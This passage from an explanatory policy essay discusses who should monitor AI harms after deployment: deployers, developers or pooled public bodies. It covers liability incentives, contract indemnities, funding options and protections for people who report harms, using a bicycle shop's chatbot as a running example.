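### The case for the deployer

The argument for deployers also has four premises:

1. The deployer chooses what to use the AI for.
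2. It profits from that use.
3. It knows the context and the people affected.
4. Whoever chooses a risk, profits from it and can see its effects should watch for harm.

In 2023 the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, asked the public how to hold companies accountable for AI and received over 1,440 comments. In one of them, *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that regulators should focus on "operators", the organisations that deploy algorithms, because they make the most important decisions about how algorithms affect society. An operator would need controls to verify that its system works as intended and to correct harmful results. Penalties would depend on intent, negligence and the harm done.

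The comment's view is based on the think tank's own 2018 report, written before ChatGPT, when organisations more often used an algorithm for one purpose. The letting agency chose to offer its tenants a chatbot, but it didn't choose to give medical advice. With a general-purpose model, customers also decide how the AI is used each time they type a question. A developer that offers a chatbot directly to the public, as OpenAI does, is also the operator.

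The deployer's profit is a reason to make it pay something, but the developer profits from the same conversations. The agency may save a few hundred dollars a month on phone calls, too little to pay for an investigator.

The premise about context has the best support. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. A burned customer would therefore probably phone the bicycle shop first. But a single shop can't see some harms. The Center for Data Innovation itself notes that more than 700 companies use the same vendor's tools to screen CVs, and that some harmful effects of sharing tools in this way are beyond any one company's control.

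Putting the whole duty on deployers could even make products less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that brings a product to safety level β₀ and a deployer that then raises it to β₁. In the simplest version, safer products earn more, and the two firms share the revenue:

Developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Deployer's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

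Here r is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ determine how much safety costs each firm. The table shows an invented example in which r = 4, the firms split the revenue equally, and c₀ and c₁ are both 1.

| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
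| The deployer must reach 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| The developer must reach 1.1 and the deployer 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

Under the rule for deployers alone, the developer knows that the deployer must reach a safety level of 1.9, so it spends less on safety itself and overall safety falls. When both have a standard to meet, safety rises and both earn more. The model assumes perfect enforcement and that customers pay for safety, which they may not do if they can't see it. It also covers safety spending in general rather than monitoring specifically. Still, the same problem could plausibly arise with monitoring, since a developer may monitor less carefully if the law requires deployers to do it.

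NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) concludes that developers and deployers should both be accountable, with developers telling deployers about intended uses and deployers telling developers what happened in practice.

### The case for pooling

Stein and colleagues argue that governments should lead in collecting and connecting evidence about AI after release. The economic argument for pooling is as follows:

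1. Evidence of a fault in a model helps everyone who uses that model.
2. Whoever finds the evidence bears the cost of finding it.
3. Each party acting alone will therefore look too little.
4. A shared body, with contributions from all of them, can do the missing work.

Suppose the swollen-battery fault costs each of the 200 shops an average of $100 a year in refunds and claims, and finding it would cost $5,000. The search would save the shops $20,000 in the first year, but no shop would spend $5,000 to save $100 a year. If they shared the cost, each would pay $25. But each would save more by letting the other 199 pay and using the result. If enough shops try this, which economists call free riding, nobody does the search.

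The argument doesn't apply to every fault. Only the bicycle firm benefits from checking its own manual, so it has enough reason to pay for the check itself. A large developer also has more reason than any shop to search for faults, because it could lose customers across its whole business over one. But it gains nothing when its discovery helps a rival correct the same fault.

Some evidence suggests that organisations share too little information about problems. Before US law required hospitals to report problems with medical devices, they reported only about half of them to any outside organisation. Voluntary sharing has worked among airline staff, so organisations tend to underinvest in sharing but do not always do so. A shared body can also fail, as the FDA did when it left most malfunction reports unread. Sidhu and colleagues expect central bodies to supplement monitoring by developers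 and deployers, not replace it.

### The incentive not to look

A company that searches for harm may find more to be liable for than a competitor that never searches. Suppose the bicycle firm receives one complaint about a swollen battery, searches its old transcripts, and finds six more customers who got the same advice. It now has to warn them, and if one of their batteries has already caused a fire, it has created evidence for a lawsuit.

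The law can strengthen a company's incentive to stay ignorant of harms. Hacker and Holweg describe a 2013 German case about Google's automatic search suggestions, some of which were defamatory. The court held that Google had to act once it knew about the harmful suggestions. Such a rule is fair to a company that could not have known, but it also rewards one that avoids finding out. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records.

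Companies also use gaps in reporting laws. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules. According to a study that Wei and Heim cite, companies in those states did not report thefts of encrypted data when the thief also took the encryption key. States that closed the gap saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

If companies are liable for dangers they should have found, they have much less to gain from not looking. Shifting the burden of proof to companies can help too. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, covers software, including AI. In some complex cases, a court can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm unless the company shows otherwise. Hacker and Holweg advise companies to keep thorough records, because a company without them will find it harder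 to defend itself. The directive covers only some harms, such as injury and damage to consumers' property, so other claims depend on national law.

### What contracts pass down

Developers can use contracts to shift much of their legal risk to customers. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) quotes the terms of several AI companies, mostly makers of programming tools. Some include an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses.

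| Company | What its terms provide |
|---|---|
| Replit | Users cover any loss Replit suffers because of their use |
| Cursor | Users cover claims that arise from unauthorised use, breaches of law or content they submit |
| JetBrains | Users cover claims about their inputs and outputs |
| Anthropic | Its total liability is limited to what the customer paid or $100, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI | It covers some claims about output for business customers, but not if they disabled or ignored safety features |

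In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane (2026) examined the consumer terms of six generative AI services and found that all six disclaimed any assurance about quality or suitability, even for paying users.

Suppose a burned customer wins $200,000 from the bicycle firm, which paid its AI developer $1,800 that year. If the contract limits the developer's liability to the amount paid, the firm can recover at most $1,800. If the customer sues the developer instead, an indemnity like JetBrains' could require the firm to cover the developer's losses. A large bank could negotiate different terms, but a twelve-person shop usually has to accept the standard ones. The firm then carries the risk of a fault that it can't investigate or correct, and the developer has less reason to look for it.

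Protection for customers can also be narrow. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) quotes exclusions from OpenAI's promise to cover copyright claims. The promise does not apply if the customer modified the output or combined it with other companies' products. Deciding whether an exclusion applies could require a complicated reconstruction of how the output was made, so a small firm would need good logs to claim the protection.

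These contracts do not bind the injured customer, who can still sue the developer where the law allows it. Being small does not protect the deployer either. Hacker and Holweg note that small firms in the EU have lighter regulatory duties but generally the same liability as large ones. They think this is right, and the size of the firm makes no difference to the customer who was burned.

Contracts could instead copy the five-day rule for drug distributors. The bicycle firm would keep transcripts and report suspected harms to the developer within five days. In return, the developer could agree to investigate, reply, and pay for faults that also appear in the unmodified model. A small firm has little power to demand such terms, so a regulator or an industry standard would probably have to set them.

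### Ways to pay

| Source of money | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Industry fees | Companies with more use can pay more | The companies may bargain over what monitors study |
| Insurance premiums | Insurers can charge careful firms less | Insurers learn mainly about harms that lead to claims |
| Public funds | The monitor doesn't depend on the companies it watches | Taxpayers cover costs that companies create |
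| Contract terms | Companies can start without a new law | The weaker party may pay for work it can't do |

A fee on use would be fairly easy to calculate because hosts can count requests to each model. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask hosts for the total volume of use and a breakdown by industry, though companies may consider the breakdown commercially sensitive. If hosts and developers paid the fee, small deployers would contribute through slightly higher prices and wouldn't need to file anything. There is a risk that payers will influence the work, as there is with Sentinel, but it would be smaller if the law fixed the fee and an independent body chose the questions.

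Insurance could pay for some monitoring and encourage more. An insurer that covers all 200 shops would see similar claims from different shops, and could require each shop to keep logs and offer a complaint channel. But existing policies may not cover the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that ordinary liability insurance might cover a developer whose AI, built into a physical product, injures someone. It is less clear that such insurance would cover advice from a shop's website. A company that nobody can successfully sue also has little reason to buy insurance.

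Public money suits work that benefits everyone but that no company would sell, such as maintaining shared definitions of harm. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start cheaply by collecting cases that are already public, then build more ambitious systems, such as an ombudsman that people could report AI harms to. They add that independent researchers need both funding and access to data.

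### Protecting people who report

Monitoring will miss cases if people fear the consequences of reporting them, however it is funded. In a survey of health workers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court.

US aviation has the best-known protection for people who report safety problems. Pilots and other staff send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on behalf of the aviation regulator. NASA has no power to punish airlines, and it removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use a report to take action against the person who sent it. The system has received over two million reports since 1975.

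Copying these rules does not guarantee the same result. The US rail regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much keener to take part, because these companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, are almost absent from the AI industry.

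Protection for firms that report harm can also be too broad. If the bicycle firm could make a transcript secret by attaching it to a report, the burned customer would lose the best evidence of what happened. A narrower rule would stop lawyers from using the report as an admission of fault but leave the original transcript available to the court. This would let the firm report honestly without helping it hide the harm.
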